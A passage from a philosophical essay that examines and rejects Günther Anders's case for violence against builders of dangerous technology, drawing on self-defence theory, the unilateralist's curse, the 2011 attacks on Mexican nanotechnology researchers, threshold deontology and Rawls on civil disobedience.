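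He also thought that nonviolence no longer earned protesters any credit. He quoted Friedrich Zimmermann, the West German interior minister, as saying that nonviolent resistance is violence because it is resistance. Anders loathed the remark, which he thought worthy of a dictator. But if officials treated even the gentlest objection as an assault, protesters gained little by avoiding violence. He didn't expect much from elections either, because he believed that radio and television had left people with no opinions of their own. His interview set off an argument, which is some evidence that people still had them.

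Anders did not think damaging property was enough either. In *La fin du Pacifisme*, he first called on opponents to disable nuclear installations, then said this would be little more than another symbol, because the protesters' tools were too simple to match the state's technology. He called such tools cries for help in the form of objects, and compared them to the bamboo arrows with which the Congolese tried to resist colonial firearms. But this comparison weakens his argument, because the Congolese did not limit themselves to property and still lost. Protesters who are too weak to stop a government by damaging its machines would still be too weak if they attacked its officials.

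When his imaginary interviewer brought up Gandhi, Anders replied that Gandhi's protests had probably been happenings too, and that they had not stopped industrialisation or relieved the misery of caste. He supposed that Gandhi had chosen nonviolence because he had nothing better, and that what mattered to Gandhi was being able to resist despite having no weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Gandhi's writings, in which he condemned people who refuse to kill only until their slower methods fail. Anders also judges Gandhi by aims that were only partly Gandhi's, and leaves out Indian independence.

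Anders's argument drew on a comparison with Hitler. He asked whether the few attempts to kill Hitler had been immoral, or whether it would have been immoral to leave him alone. Most people agree with Anders that the attempts were justified. But Hitler had ordered mass killing, he had made open opposition almost impossible, and there was some reason to think that the regime depended on him. Anyone who applies the same judgment to a reactor engineer or an elected minister has to show that these conditions hold there too, but Anders mostly relied on the claim that the new danger was larger.

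### The replies to Anders

The Argentine historian Osvaldo Bayer, who reported the replies in an August 1987 essay, sided with Anders and complained that the critics offered nothing new. But several of the objections he reports are good.

Heinrich Albertz, a Protestant pastor, had resigned as mayor of West Berlin after a policeman killed a student demonstrator. He wrote that anyone who publicly incites violence must be ready to march into the fire himself, which Anders could not do at his age, and that every future terrorist would find a justification in Anders's philosophy. The first objection does not weaken Anders's argument, since an old man can be right about what younger people should do. The second is more serious, because Anders meant to permit violence in a particular emergency but left each reader to decide who was preparing the end of the world.

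Hark Bohm objected that President Kennedy was followed by Johnson, and Johnson by Nixon. Jürgen Dahl shared almost all of Anders's pessimism, and admitted that he had lost even the "small hope" he once placed in informing the public. Yet he believed that violence would only strengthen the violence of the state. He thought people without hope should keep doing something out of self-respect, because nobody knows for certain what will happen. Klaus Meyer-Abich similarly argued that violence would harden an industrial system that needed softening. He wanted more democracy outside parliament, starting in neighbourhoods.

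Petra Kelly, a Green member of the West German parliament, accepted Anders's account of the danger but rejected his conclusion. She answered the charge of cowardice with Gandhi's remark that a man armed to the teeth may be a coward at heart. She also said that there were untried nonviolent methods and many people still to be convinced. Klaus Vack called for an escalation of civil disobedience but, as Bayer complained, did not explain how to spread it.

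A few respondents were closer to Anders. Robert Jungk, who had written a book on the "atomic state", took the call for violence to mean that the movement needed more and more energy. He proposed that West Germany gradually disarm its police, and said that if the authorities chose repression, they would be to blame for any violence that followed. The journalist Erich Kuby went further and described those in power as potential mass murderers. But he conceded that individuals who committed violence for reasons of conscience would change nothing in the circumstances of the time, though he thought posterity might name streets after them.

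Kuby's concession is important because he was not a pacifist. He accepted nearly everything in Anders's case except the sixth premise, that violence would help.

### Whether the builders are liable

Philosophers have since developed a more exact account of self-defence than Anders had, and it usually begins with liability. A person is liable to a defensive harm if she has lost her right not to suffer it, so that whoever inflicts it does not wrong her. Liability is always to a particular harm, so someone may be liable to be shoved but not shot, or to lose her licence but not to be injured.

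Jeff McMahan, whose *Killing in War* (2009) is one of the main works on the subject, bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. This clearly covers an attacker who wants to kill. McMahan's hard case is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suffers a freak failure and heads towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by killing him. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose to do something he knew carried a small risk to others, and if one of the two must die, it is fairer that it be the one who made that choice.

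Many people find this harsh. Jonathan Quong, in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), argues that a person is liable when she treats others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have. An attacker does this, but a careful driver does not, because careful driving is permissible even given pedestrians' full rights. Seth Lazar has objected to McMahan that the driver's responsibility is too slight to settle which of two people may be killed.

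People who build a technology that might prove catastrophic fall somewhere between the driver and the attacker. Like the driver, they usually mean no harm. But drivers impose a small, familiar risk on one another, and nearly everyone benefits from driving. A laboratory may impose a much larger risk on billions of people who have no say and may never share in the gains. If its staff know the risk is large and carry on, they look more like someone who races through a crowded street. The result of Quong's test depends heavily on how large the risk is, which experts dispute.

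The driver also differs from the builders because his car is already heading for the pedestrian. Every motorist imposes some risk, but nobody concludes from the case that pedestrians may shoot motorists stopped at traffic lights because they might one day lose control. For McMahan, liability depends on the facts and not just on the defender's beliefs. If a technology has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, someone who attacks its builders to prevent that catastrophe has a nine in ten chance of attacking people whose work would never have killed anyone.

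Defenders of force can answer with the example of Russian roulette. A man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and starts to pull the trigger. Five times out of six nothing would happen, yet most people think the stranger may use force to stop him. I think this answer is right but limited.

The example of the man with the revolver shows that a threat need not be certain to justify defensive force. But he acts only for the thrill, his victim can see what he is doing, and stopping him ends the danger.

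People who build or maintain dangerous technology generally have reasons. Officers who maintain nuclear weapons believe that they prevent wars, reactor engineers may believe that they save people from coal smoke, and some AI researchers say that they build powerful systems because less careful people would otherwise build them first. On McMahan's distinction between justification and excuse, an officer who really is preventing a war is justified and not liable to defensive harm, while one who is sincerely wrong is only excused, which lowers his blame but may leave him liable to some degree. Someone who proposes to harm the officer therefore has to be right about deterrence, on which informed people have disagreed for eighty years.

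Liability may also depend on how much each person contributes to the threat. Helen Frowe argues in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that people can be liable for contributing indirectly to an unjust threat, including some civilians in wartime. Few large projects would exist without indirect contributors, and it would be odd if everyone could escape responsibility by dividing the work finely enough. But if small contributions count, it is difficult to say where liability ends, since the cleaner, the shareholder, the taxpayer and the customer all contribute something. Lazar presents this as a dilemma about war, in which far too many civilians are liable to be killed if a little responsibility is enough, and many soldiers are not liable if it takes a lot.

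This dilemma is a serious problem for Anders. He wrote that it was enough for the powerful "merely" to accept the possibility of humanity's destruction, but also that ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries faced the danger with folded arms. He could reasonably reply that ministers have power and ordinary citizens do not. But then responsibility must depend on what a person could have changed, and his own philosophy of technology implies that people can change very little. Dries (2013) makes a related criticism in *Technischer Totalitarismus*, that Anders described a world in which technology had come to rule and gradually disempowered human beings, then demanded violence against a "power elite" as if somebody were in charge after all.

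Some senior people who knowingly conceal a grave danger are probably liable to some penalty, perhaps dismissal, damages or prison, and the state may use force to arrest them. That does not make them liable to be killed by a stranger. Liability is much harder to establish for a junior engineer who believes the safety case.

### Proportionality

Defensive harm is proportionate if it is not excessive in relation to the harm it prevents. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to it, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to everyone else, such as a passer-by or the victims of a reprisal. Narrow proportionality becomes stricter as the liable people's responsibility shrinks.

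Proportionality seems at first to be the easiest condition for Anders to meet, since almost any harm is small compared with the end of humanity. The numbers can seem to support him even when the risk is low and there are many contributors. If a project with ten thousand workers has a one per cent chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is ten thousand, or one for each worker.

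Proportionality compares a harm with what inflicting it would prevent, not with the victim's share of the danger. If someone else takes over a dead worker's job the following month, the killing prevents almost no expected deaths, however large the catastrophe might be. If it also makes the project more secretive, or makes governments less willing to listen to people who warn about it, expected deaths may rise. In that case the attack fails the narrow test because it harms the victim without any benefit, and the wide test because it increases the danger to everyone else.

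### Necessity and imminence

Harm is necessary only if no less harmful option would protect the victims about as well. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) treats this as a comparison of risks, in which a defender may choose a more harmful option only if it adds enough safety to justify the extra harm. She can therefore be required to take a slightly less reliable option if it spares somebody's life.

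McMahan thinks that nobody is liable to unnecessary harm, so an attacker who suffers it is wronged. Frowe thinks that an attacker can be liable to such harm, although inflicting it may still be wrong. Their disagreement matters little in practice here, because unnecessary killing is wrong on either view.

Anders concluded that peaceful methods would not work mainly because none had worked yet, and events soon made that conclusion look hasty. One of his examples was Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where he thought the fight over a planned nuclear reprocessing plant was close to an undeclared civil war. The plant was never finished, and Mosshammer credits the protests together with successful lawsuits. Some protesters fought with the police, so the victory was not purely nonviolent, but it did not require killing government ministers. In the book Anders also compared the stationing of American Pershing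 II missiles in West Germany to suicide. In December 1987, the year the book came out, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished those missiles. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023, as required by law.

To show that violence was necessary, Anders had to compare what peaceful means achieved with what violence would have achieved in the same period, and he never did. A defender can fairly say that the treaty removed only one class of missile, that it is uncertain how much the protesters contributed to it, that both powers kept enough warheads to destroy each other, and that thirty-six years is a long time to wait for a reactor to close. But violence isn't necessary just because peaceful means are slow or only partly successful.

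Lawyers have traditionally insisted that an attack must be imminent, or about to happen, before force in self-defence is justified, but many philosophers regard imminence as a rough guide to necessity. Suppose a kidnapper says he will kill his prisoner on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him is on Tuesday. It would be absurd to make her wait. By the same reasoning, if the last chance to stop a technology comes long before it does any harm, the distance of the harm is not in itself a reason to do nothing.

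The prisoner, however, knows what the kidnapper intends and when he will act, and cannot call the police. People who fear a new technology may know neither the intent nor the timing, and they can usually turn to a court, a newspaper or a legislature. Imminence also helps to decide when a private person may act without the state. If public institutions have time to judge the case, the usual reason for letting an individual judge it alone does not apply. States that strike early against distant threats face a similar problem, but they at least have inspectors and intelligence services.

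Anders tried to avoid the difficulty by claiming that the emergency was permanent. This is partly plausible for nuclear weapons, because a launch order could come at any minute. But the danger has existed since 1945, which has left time for argument, elections and treaties. A permanent emergency would also give everyone a licence to use violence on their own judgement, with no event to start it and no agreed event to end it. Anders said the licence would lapse once the danger was gone, but that may never happen, because people will still know how to make a bomb.

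### Whether the harm would avert anything

The last condition is a reasonable prospect of success. Harming someone is hard to call defence if it will not protect anybody. Bohm raised this kind of objection in his line about the presidents. Large projects are built to survive losing members, who regularly retire, fall ill and take other jobs.

A few scientists and leaders may be hard to replace, and defenders of force sometimes narrow their argument to these people. But outsiders cannot easily tell who they are, and removing them may put someone worse in charge. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 did not expect his death alone to end the war, so they planned to take over the government afterwards. Anders had no plan for what would follow and only hoped that frightened people would stop.

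That hope changes the nature of the act, because a person who is hurt to frighten others on a project is being used as a warning to them. A central principle for Quong is that people may not ordinarily be used as a means in this way. Self-defence permits stopping an attacker because of what he is doing, but it does not obviously permit injuring him so that his colleagues will resign. Even if he is liable for his own small contribution, it takes a further argument to show that he is liable for theirs.

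Fear can also have the opposite effect. People under attack may accept guards and secrecy and come to see every critic as an enemy. Dahl and Meyer-Abich both expected something like this in 1987. Neither offered systematic evidence, but Anders offered none for the effect he wanted either, and the burden of proof is surely on the person who proposes to kill.

Some philosophers reject or loosen the success condition. Daniel Statman has argued that a victim who cannot save herself from a rapist or a murderer may still fight back, because doing so defends her honour. Anders sometimes wrote in this spirit, as when he said that nothing is more undignified than humility towards people without scruples. The idea is attractive in Statman's cases, where a culpable attacker is degrading a particular victim, but it doesn't fit an engineer who has never heard of her supposed victim and thinks she is making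 him safer. And if a person makes a catastrophe more likely by defending his honour, he puts other people's lives at risk for its sake.

### Which premises survive

The first premise is true of nuclear weapons to the extent that a large nuclear war could kill much of humanity, though it is uncertain whether it could kill everyone. It is not true of nuclear power. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that up to about four thousand of the people most exposed to the disaster's radiation might eventually die of it. Some critics think this figure is much too low, but no serious estimate comes near extinction. Anders treated the reactor and the bomb as one danger. Anyone who applies his argument to a newer technology has to assess that technology's danger separately rather than infer it from Hiroshima.

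The third premise holds up best. Suppose that a technician finds a colleague about to release a lethal pathogen, that nobody else can arrive in time, and that she can stop him only by force. She may use force regardless of her country's law, including lethal force if nothing less will work, because the colleague knows what he is doing, the release is seconds away, and stopping him will prevent it. None of the philosophers discussed here would require her to wait for official authorisation. An absolute pacifist would disagree, but would have to justify that position to the people the pathogen would kill.

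Anders needed the fourth premise to extend this right from the technician to everybody, at all times. Many people can hold a right of defence at once, and they may defend others, perhaps including people who do not yet exist. But the conditions on the right still apply, however large the danger. If a million people are threatened and violence by any of them would be useless or unnecessary, none of them may use it.

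The second premise is partly true, since knowingly exposing people to a grave risk can wrong them, and the law is often slow to address this. But it doesn't support lethal force against everyone Anders had in mind. The fifth premise was at best unproven when he wrote it, and within three years events had counted against it in at least two of the disputes he cared about. The sixth had almost no support, even among respondents who shared his anger, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow, however bad the danger is.

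A defender of force could still object that the technician's case is useless in practice, because by the time a threat from a new technology is that clear, there may be no technician in the room and nothing left to stop. An ethics that permits force only when the evidence is good may permit it only when it is too late. This is a real drawback, and the conditions of self-defence do not guarantee a safe outcome. But acting earlier means acting with worse information about who is responsible, what they will do and whether force would help, and an error cannot be undone. The objection is a strong reason to set up inspections, alarms and the legal power to halt a project well before the last moment, but only a weak reason to let frightened individuals decide alone whom to kill.

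Some defenders would then drop the claim that the builders are liable and argue only that many more people would live. This lesser-evil justification requires more evidence than self-defence does, because it would mean sacrificing people who have kept their right not to be attacked.

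## How weighing harms argues for and against escalation

A lesser-evil justification for force usually starts by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the reduction in risk. About eight billion people are alive. If a technology might kill all of them, an act that lowers the chance by one percentage point saves eighty million lives in expectation, meaning on average across many similar situations. Lowering it by a thousandth of a percentage point still saves eighty thousand. A burnt building or even a death looks small by comparison, and the figures grow much larger if future generations also count.

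Health authorities use similar reasoning when they accept that a vaccine will seriously harm a few people because it protects many more, and hardly anyone calls them extremists. Defenders of the argument can add that doing nothing is also a choice, and that other people bear the risk of it.

The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because each vaccinated person shares in the benefit and can usually refuse. But the victims of a catastrophe could not refuse either, so this objection is unlikely to persuade someone who judges actions by their total harm. A better way to object is to accept that method and check whether the total was calculated correctly.

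### The missing half of the sum

An act that can lower a risk can usually raise it too, and the same eight billion lives multiply both effects. Take an invented act of force that has a 1% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. It also has a 60% chance of raising the risk by 0.2 points, perhaps through the secrecy and backlash it provokes. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is:

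(0.01 × −5) + (0.60 × 0.2) = −0.05 + 0.12 = +0.07

So the act makes the catastrophe more likely. The full sum is a net loss of 5.6 million lives, although the first term alone is a gain of four million.

The size of the stakes determines how much the act matters, but not whether it does any good. If the catastrophe would kill eight million people instead of eight billion, the expected loss falls to 5,600. If it would also prevent trillions of future lives, the expected loss becomes enormous. In a small emergency, the direct harm to the victim is a large part of the total, and it is the part that people can see. With billions of lives at stake, that harm almost disappears from the total, and the answer depends on the difference between two small numbers, each calculated by multiplying guesses.

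Modest changes to the guesses can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Expected change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.07 |
| The chance of success is 3%, not 1% | −0.03 |
| The chance of making things worse is 20%, not 60% | −0.01 |
| Making things worse adds 0.05 points, not 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Success cuts the risk by 2 points, not 5 | +0.10 |

Nobody can measure these quantities. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%. To detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points with the usual statistical methods, a researcher would need several hundred thousand comparable histories in which someone committed the act and as many in which nobody did, but there is only one history. Research on past campaigns gives some idea of how often violent movements succeed, and research on public opinion gives some idea of the backlash, but neither can establish the probability that a particular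 attack will change the future of a technology.

A defender of force may rightly reply that the example doesn't show that force always adds risk, since the same uncertainty means it might reduce the risk. If the chance of success really were 3%, someone who only weighs harms would have to approve of the act, and anyone who found that intolerable would be relying on something besides weighing harms. But a person who can't tell whether an act raises or lowers the risk can be confident of only one of its effects, the injury to the victim.

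Harm reduction means choosing the least harmful available option, so an attack should also be compared with every alternative, not just with doing nothing. Someone who goes to prison for an attack gives up decades of other work. If that work would have cut the risk by 0.01 points, an attack that cuts it by 0.005 points is the worse choice.

The sum should also include what happens after the first attack. If it fails, the danger is as great as before and there are probably fewer lawful options left, so the multiplication used to justify the first attack can now be used to justify a harsher one. The other side can use the same argument. About sixty million people die each year, and someone who believes that a technology will end most disease may calculate that a month's delay would mean millions more deaths, and could conclude that force against the campaigners who delay it is the lesser evil.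 If both sides reason this way, each attack gives the other side better evidence that it faces an emergency. An estimate of 0.2 points for the damage done by one act may then be much too low.

### Why somebody is likely to get it wrong

Even if most people weigh the harms well, one person who weighs them badly is enough to cause an attack. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, which arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each wants what is best for everyone and relies on her own judgement.

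Suppose that 100 well-meaning people could each commit some harmful act, and that each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it justified and going ahead. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 87%. Even with only 35 people, it is slightly more likely than not that somebody will act.

In the paper's model, the act has a true value V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good, and each person's estimate is V* plus a random error. F(d) is the probability that the error is no larger than d. One person then wrongly judges a harmful act beneficial with probability 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N people does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. Bostrom and colleagues consider normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so that the net harm is about the size of a typical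 error, the chance that somebody acts is about a half with only four people. An individual error rate of 2% corresponds to a true value of about −2. The hundred people in the example are therefore considering a clearly harmful act, and at least one of them will probably carry it out.

A similar effect occurs in auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price. Someone who finds that she alone considers an attack justified may likewise have overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

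The 87% figure assumes that people make mistakes independently, but people in a real movement read the same essays and talk to the same friends, so they will often be wrong together. If all hundred always reached the same verdict, the chance that anyone acted would fall to 2%, but if anyone did, all hundred would. The figure is also too high because many people who think an attack justified would never carry one out, though it would rise in a movement with thousands of members.

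Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This works badly for violence, because people who plan an attack have to keep it secret and so discuss it mainly with those who already agree. The second is for each person to estimate the act's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic of those able to do it. In a simple version of the model, a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above 0, but the best policy for a group of four is for each to act only if her estimate is above 1. The third is for each person to keep her own view but defer to something else, such as the law or a majority vote, when deciding whether to act.

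Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the people able to act could be skewed, since it leaves out some who lack the ability only because they had already decided the act was a bad idea. This seems especially true of violence. The people equipped to commit it will mostly be those who already favoured it, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is justified.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse does not affect every kind of agent equally, because people who fully allowed for what others know and might do could avoid most of the damage. That is true, and the second remedy depends on it, but frightened people who already have a plan seem unlikely to make those allowances.

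A more serious objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if people had always conformed in the way they recommend. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites the admission to argue that unilateral action has mostly helped. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did good. Ellsberg's leak also differs from an attack because he gave the public information and left other people to decide what to do with it, whereas an attacker makes an irreversible decision for them.

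People who fear a technology can fairly argue that the unilateralist's curse applies to its builders. If twenty laboratories could build a dangerous system and nineteen judge it too risky, the twentieth may build it anyway. This is perhaps the best use of the idea. But an attacker who acts alone against that laboratory is also a unilateralist and could also be wrong. A rule that binds all twenty laboratories would address the problem more directly.

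### The attacks on nanotechnology researchers in Mexico

The worked example assumed that the catastrophe could really happen, but attackers can be wrong about that too. In 2011 a group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery claimed responsibility for several attacks on people at Mexican universities who were connected with nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of billionths of a metre). In its manifesto, the group predicted that the research would turn the Earth into "grey goo" ruled by intelligent machines too small to see. *Armed Resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a feature in *Nature*, reported that the group also feared pollution by tiny particles and blamed technology and civilisation as a whole for any environmental disaster. Popular Science's *Unabomber-Inspired Group Sends Bombs to Nanotechnology Researchers* (2011) said that the group might be one person.

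The engineer K. Eric Drexler described grey goo in *Engines of Creation* (1986) as a worst case in which self-copying machines run out of control. But seven years before the attacks, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He wrote that runaway copying did not break any law of physics, but machines that do not copy themselves had turned out to be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building self-copying ones. He was more worried about what people would choose to do with nanotechnology while competing for wealth and power. Drexler could have been wrong, and he had an interest in the field's reputation, but anyone prepared to injure people over his scenario needed a good answer to his reasons for dropping it.

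The attacks injured a security guard, an instructor and two academics. The attackers had not meant to harm the more badly hurt academic, a robotics researcher. A relative of his colleague told Phillips that the researcher would have lifelong health problems.

The research continued. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated a nanotechnology department in Puebla, told Phillips that enrolment in Mexico's nanotechnology programmes had risen from 500 students in 2011 to 800 in 2012. There is little sign of deterrence in these figures, though they do not show that the attacks attracted students. Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group, a small organisation that wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, thought the attacks were "benefiting the development of nanotechnology" because they had polarised the discussion. She had an obvious reason to distance herself from the attackers, but her complaint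 is plausible. Some researchers were accusing her organisation of stoking fear, and she had to deny any connection with the violence when she might have been talking about safety tests.

If no runaway machines were coming, the attacks could not have saved anyone from them, however many lives the attackers believed were at stake. The attacks' only effects would have been the injuries and any harm to the case for regulation.

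The attackers may not have been sincerely weighing harms. Torres Soriano, in *On the Margins of Terrorist Propaganda*, presents the group as an extreme case of people who write mainly to express themselves and provoke, with little interest in persuading anyone. So the case is better evidence that people can use a speculative danger as a pretext for violence than that conscientious people will miscalculate harms.

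### Rules for people who distrust themselves

One argument for a binding rule against violence is psychological. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggested that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. They would not notice the fault, because seizing power would seem right to them. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". His remedy is for people to adopt, for the good of the group, a rule against seizing power even when doing so would benefit the group.

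Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky imagines replying that no human can be in that position, because humans run on corrupted hardware and can't be certain that the killing would save the five. He then admits that this reply seems like a dodge, since people do face such choices. He regards the prohibition on killing as "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", rather than as right in itself.

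The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky offers no experiments to support it. The argument could survive without it, since any strong tendency to overrate the case for violence would justify a similar rule. But the rule depends on the direction of the error, and Yudkowsky himself says that creatures who exaggerated the harm their self-serving acts did to others would need the opposite rule. A defender of force could claim that humans are more like those creatures than Yudkowsky thinks, because most people have jobs and families and are afraid of prison, so they too readily find reasons to do nothing. That may well be true of most people, but it is less likely to be true of the people the rule is meant to restrain, the few who are seriously planning an attack and may gain admiration or feel less helpless as a result.

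A person who doubts her reasoning when it recommends violence perhaps shouldn't trust it very far when it predicts a catastrophe either. She can still act on a doubtful forecast by writing, lobbying or paying for research. If she turns out to be wrong, she can stop with little harm done, whereas she could not undo a killing.

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness*, proposed a check that does not depend on introspection. He used "meanness" to mean anything from public shaming to prison, and thought it was harder to excuse when people inflict it on their own initiative. If a community coordinates meanness through known rules, people can predict and avoid it. Coordinated meanness is also rarer, because a majority has to want it, whereas any angry person can act alone.

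That second advantage partly answers the unilateralist's curse. If the hundred people in the earlier example needed 51 votes before anyone could act, independent error rates of 2% would practically never lead to an attack, though errors that most of them shared still would. Alexander accepts this, and says that legality sets only "a minimum bar" for people who want harsh policies. Eric Rall, one of his readers, added that governments can take far more in taxes than thieves could ever steal. Similarly, a state that coordinates a mistaken use of force can do much more damage than one attacker. Alexander's rule still leaves a convinced person free to try to persuade the majority.

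### How high to set a threshold

For Yudkowsky, a rule against killing is a tool for getting better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts consequentialists with deontologists, who think some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results, such as violating a person's rights. Many deontologists still find it hard to believe that killing one innocent person to save a whole city is never permissible. As a compromise, threshold deontology holds that killing the innocent is wrong even if it would save two people, or twenty, but becomes permissible once the harm at stake passes some very high level.

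It is hard to say where the threshold should be, and why. If it is a million lives, a person may not kill to save 999,999 people but may kill to save a million, although the last person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. Somebody could even make a forbidden killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes legal philosopher Larry Alexander's complaint that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary, and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

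Cook argues in a thesis that the view is still properly deontological, and emphasises that constraints on what people may do come first. That does not settle where the threshold should lie. A defender could let ordinary moral intuitions set it, which is reasonable up to a point. People can agree that one man is bald and another is not without knowing how many hairs make the difference. Likewise, the lack of a sharp boundary between two lives and a billion does not show that the two cases are alike. But ordinary intuitions developed around much smaller emergencies, and they are hard to combine into a consistent rule. Requiring a thousand lives saved for each life taken, which may sound suitably strict, would forbid killing ten million people even if all eight billion people on Earth would otherwise die.

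Uncertainty is a bigger problem than the blurred boundary. If expected lives count towards a threshold of a million, a one in eight thousand chance of saving eight billion people is enough to meet it, so a threshold in expected lives hardly restrains anyone when the feared event is extinction. A deontologist can fix this by requiring it to be almost certain both that the disaster would happen without the killing and that the killing would prevent it. The act in the worked example has only a 1% chance of success, so it would fail that test even if the expected change in risk were favourable.

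### Tiny chances of enormous gains

People who weigh harms without any threshold face the same problem more directly. Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of a large enough good above a modest good that is certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be is committed to fanaticism. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an extraordinary reward in return. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

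Some serious philosophers defend fanaticism, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One argument for it starts from the premise that it is always worth giving up a hundredth of one's chance of a prize to make the prize ten times better. Each exchange looks sensible, but a thousand of them reduce a certain prize to a chance of about one in 23,000, and every further exchange reduces it more. A person who refuses the final gamble has to explain which exchange she would have rejected, or else deny that a long series of improvements makes the last gamble better than the first.

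The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in ten thousand as zero. But under that rule, a town of a million people could ignore a hazard that gave each resident a one in twenty thousand chance of death, even though it would probably kill about fifty of them.

It is not fanatical to fear a technology that has a one in a hundred chance of causing disaster, since people insure their houses against less likely losses. It is fanatical to admit that an attack will almost certainly achieve nothing and still defend it by the size of the stakes alone. Someone who counts the tiny chance that an attack prevents catastrophe must also count the chances that it makes catastrophe more likely. The engineer he wants to injure might have been the one to notice a fatal defect in the system, and the attack might set off a conflict that makes everything worse. He can't estimate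 those chances any better than he can estimate the chance of success, so even a committed fanatic has no general reason to favour violence.

### Whether a rule should bend when disaster is certain

Suppose the consequences are known. A man unknowingly carrying a pathogen is about to walk out of a sealed laboratory. Tests have shown that the pathogen would kill most of humanity, he can't hear any warning, and a guard can stop him only by shooting him. He is innocent and has not forfeited his right not to be killed, so self-defence does not obviously justify killing him. An absolutist about killing innocent people would have to let him leave. Most other people would probably say that the guard may shoot, and that something terrible has happened to the man. It is hard to see why we should keep a rule that lets billions die to spare him.

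If the rule makes an exception for the guard, people who merely feel sure will claim it too, which is the problem Kavka raised. Yudkowsky noticed this in his own example of a rule that forbids taking power when it *seems* that this would help the group. He wrote that people will answer that in their case it doesn't just seem that way.

In 2005 German lawmakers tried to write such an exception in advance, with a law that allowed the air force to shoot down an airliner that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in 2006 because it treated the innocent people on board as mere means of saving others. The next year the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect the public. His approach keeps the law absolute and leaves the person who breaks it to answer for the decision afterwards.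 It also raises the unilateralist's problem again, because the decision falls to whoever is most willing to break the law. However, a minister with radar data and advisers is much better informed than a private person acting on a theory.

The guard's case is easier to accept than most because other people could check the facts he acts on. The tests exist, and anyone in the room can see the man at the door. A prediction about what a technology will do in ten years cannot be checked that way today, however alarming it is. If the evidence ever becomes that good, a private person is unlikely to be the only one who has it.

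## Civil disobedience and damage to property

Few people who break the law over a dangerous technology face a choice like the guard's. Most sit in doorways or interrupt meetings, and a small number break equipment. These acts fall between lawful protest and injuring people. They are easier to defend than violence because the harm they do is smaller and usually repairable. But they still burden people who have not agreed to it, often in a democracy where the protesters could have voted, lobbied or sued instead.

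### When a citizen may break the law

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act that breaks the law, usually to change a law or government policy. The protester need not break the law she objects to, so she may trespass to oppose a war. She acts openly and accepts her punishment, which shows that she is sincere and respects the law in general. Rawls regarded civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. He wrote that it may warn people but "is not itself a threat".

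He thought that in a nearly just society, people may normally disobey in this way under three conditions:

- The injustice is substantial and clear.
- The protesters have already made ordinary political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
- If many groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they limit their actions so that together they do not undermine respect for the law.

The requirement of a clear injustice is the hardest one to meet for someone who fears a new technology. Rawls mainly meant violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, because everyone can see them. He thought unjust economic policies were a poor target because it is hard to establish that they are unjust. A forecast of what AI will do in ten years is also hard to establish. A campaigner can answer that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent is itself a clear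 injustice. That is true if the risk is serious, but she and her fellow citizens disagree about whether it is.

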